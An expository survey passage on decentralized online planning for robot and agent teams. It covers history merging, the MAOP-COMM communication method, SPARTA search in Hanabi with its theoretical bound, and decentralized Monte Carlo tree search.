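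In *Game Theoretic Control for Robot Teams* (2005), Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues limit the size of the games by merging histories when the worst-case expected loss from treating them alike is small. Unlike lossless clustering, this can produce mismatched actions. According to Roth, the approach allows occasional clashes in return for good average performance. Emery-Montemerlo's thesis, *Game-Theoretic Control for Robot Teams* (2005), used this approach to build real-time controllers for games of tag with simulated and physical robots.

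### A shared pool of histories

Wu, Zilberstein and Chen (2009), in *Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication*, limit the number of histories and use messages to repair mistakes. They developed the method further in *Online planning for multi-agent systems with bounded communication* (2011). In the 2009 version, called MAOP-COMM, every agent maintains an identical pool of possible joint histories and does the following at each step:

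1. Extend every joint history in the pool with every possible joint observation.
2. Check whether its own observation contradicts the pool. If so, broadcast its history as soon as a channel is available.
3. If the agents have communicated, replace the pool with the true joint history and choose the best joint action for it.
4. Otherwise, search for a joint rule that maps histories to actions, improving one agent's part at a time, and act on its own history.
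5. Merge an agent's histories if the rule gives them the same action, keeping one of them at random.

The agents share a random seed and a fixed order for breaking ties, so their pools and rules stay identical without messages. In box pushing, merging leaves each agent with at most four histories, one for each action, and the next observation expands these to at most 20. Without merging, ten steps without communication would produce about 95 trillion joint histories.

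Wu and colleagues prove that merging is lossless if the merged histories have the same optimal policy for all remaining steps. Finding those policies would mean solving the whole problem, so MAOP-COMM compares only the next action instead.

After one sound, an agent in Dec-Tiger should listen again whether it heard "left" or "right", so the planner merges the two histories. The pool may then record "left" for an agent that heard "right", which loses the evidence needed to choose a door. Messages wouldn't fix this at the threshold of 0.01 used in the experiments, because even a misleading sound is far too common to count as a contradiction. Wu and colleagues left Dec-Tiger out of their tests because it has only two observations per agent.

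They tested five problems with larger observation sets, averaging 20 runs on each. They compared the results with Dec-Comm, an earlier algorithm by Roth and colleagues based on shared possible beliefs, here approximated with 100 samples. The table shows total rewards over 100 steps, with the share of steps on which agents communicated in brackets. Messages carried no penalty.

| Problem | No messages | MAOP-COMM | Dec-Comm | Messages at every step |
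|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 89.95 | 90.35 (0%) | 90.0 (0%) | 90.6 |
| 3 × 3 grid | 15.3 | 17.1 (12%) | 14.9 (78%) | 24.7 |
| Box pushing | −16.0 | 441.95 (12%) | 296.5 (60%) | 880.5 |
| Soccer, 2 × 3 | 1,157.8 | 1,933.9 (15%) | 1,441.6 (31%) | 1,933.6 |
| Soccer, 3 × 3 | 803.6 | 1,679.5 (27%) | 1,044.4 (71%) | 1,808.2 |

On the larger soccer problem, which has 16,131 states, MAOP-COMM needed about 2.5 seconds per step. Its advantage over Dec-Comm is less consistent over shorter horizons. On box pushing, for example, Dec-Comm earned more reward over 10 and 20 steps, and slightly more over 50.

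Lookahead without messages can also fail badly in box pushing. On a version with noisy sensors that restarts the agents in random positions, it scored −16, barely better than standing still, which would lose about 20 points under the usual step penalty. The offline planner MBDP-OC scored 503.8 without messages on a version that also restarts randomly, though the sensors may differ. Looking one step ahead gives agents little help in deciding which box to push together.

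*Observation-Based Multi-Agent Planning with Communication*, a later paper by Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum, estimates the value of each message and adjusts how much agents communicate as the penalty for sending messages changes.

### Searching on top of an agreed policy

Agents can also start from a complete joint policy and use lookahead only to improve on it. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) does this for Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. The players build five stacks of cards in order, but each sees only the others' hands. They can give a limited number of hints, and their other moves can convey information if they have agreed on conventions.

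In this method, SPARTA, the agreed policy is called the *blueprint*. In SPARTA's simpler version, only one player searches and everyone else follows the blueprint. The searching player keeps an exact belief about the hidden cards and updates it from the other players' moves. For each possible action, it simulates many continuations in which everybody, including itself, follows the blueprint. It then takes the action with the best average score.

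If two players search independently, each interprets the other's moves as blueprint moves when they may not be, so its beliefs become wrong. Lerer and colleagues report poor results in that case.

In the multi-agent version, each player therefore reproduces its partner's search, using the same random seed. The partner's choice depended on the player's own hand, which the player can't see, so the player has to repeat the search for every hand it might hold. In two-player Hanabi, there can be nearly 10 million such hands.

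Players can postpone reconstructing their partner's searches until later moves have ruled out most hands. They agree on a maximum number of possibilities to process. A player searches only if it has already reconstructed all its partner's earlier searches, and otherwise follows the blueprint. With a limit of 10,000, players could search on 86% of turns, compared with 50% when only one of them searched.

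These are the average scores for two players, with the percentage of perfect games in brackets:

| Blueprint | No search | One player searches | Both search |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot (hand-written) | 22.99 (29.6%) | 24.21 (59.1%) | 24.46 (64.8%) |
| DQN (learned) | 23.45 (46.8%) | 24.30 (63.5%) | 24.49 (67.7%) |
| SAD (learned) | 24.08 (56.1%) | 24.53 (71.1%) | 24.61 (75.5%) |

Most of the gain comes from having one player search. With SmartBot, a game took about two core-hours when one player searched and 90 when both searched with the limit set to 10,000.

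### What "no worse than the blueprint" means

A searching player always includes the blueprint's own action among the options it compares. If the player's estimates are exact, taking the action it chooses and then following the blueprint is worth at least as much as following the blueprint throughout. Searching again on later turns can raise this value but not lower it.

Simulated averages contain errors, so the theorem allows for some loss:

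V(search) − V(blueprint) ≥ −2TΔ|A| / √N

Here T is the maximum length of the game, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulations per step. For a 40-turn game with a range of 25 points and 20 actions, the theorem permits a loss of up to 400 points with 10,000 simulations per step, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the range of scores. Lowering this limit to one point would take 1.6 billion simulations per step. The theorem shows that the method is sound in the limit, but the evidence that it works with realistic computation comes from the experiments.

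The guarantee also requires all players to know the blueprint exactly and to agree on who searches and how. SPARTA further assumes that every player sees every action, which is true in Hanabi but not in Dec-Tiger.

Even with perfect estimates, the result may not be optimal for the team. In the 2/6/−10 game, if both agents choose a under the blueprint, a searching agent keeps choosing a, so the team misses the possible payoff of 6.

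In five-player Hanabi, search from the SAD blueprint ended at least a point below what a team can achieve. With one player searching, the score rose from 23.01 to 23.91, but *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) lists 24.94 for SPARTA with a hand-written blueprint whose hints encode instructions to all players at once. For two players, nobody knows how far 24.61 is from the optimum, because some shuffles make a perfect score impossible and the highest possible average is unknown.

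Looking further ahead could find better combinations of moves, but searching over two moves, one per player, would involve about 20²⁰ joint policies. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) avoids listing them by continuing to train the policy during play. The method scored 24.62 in ordinary two-player Hanabi, indistinguishable from SPARTA's 24.61. It significantly outperformed SPARTA on a harder variant, where the blueprint left more room for improvement.

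### Tree search for teams

Monte Carlo tree search looks several steps ahead by running simulations and concentrating on the branches that seem promising. An agent in a team also has to predict what its partners will do. In *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models* (Czechowski et al., 2020), one agent at a time learns a model of its teammates from past simulations and then improves its own policy. If the learned models are perfect, the policies keep improving and eventually converge to a Nash equilibrium, which is the same guarantee that JESP provides.

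Recent work also addresses the number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million joint actions, and a tree that branches on all of them quickly becomes unmanageable. *MALinZero* (2025) uses a low-dimensional search, and *NonZero* (2026) uses interactions between agents to guide exploration. Narrowing the choice of joint actions makes deeper lookahead more practical for large teams, but agents with different private histories can still disagree about which joint action is best, so their actions may clash.
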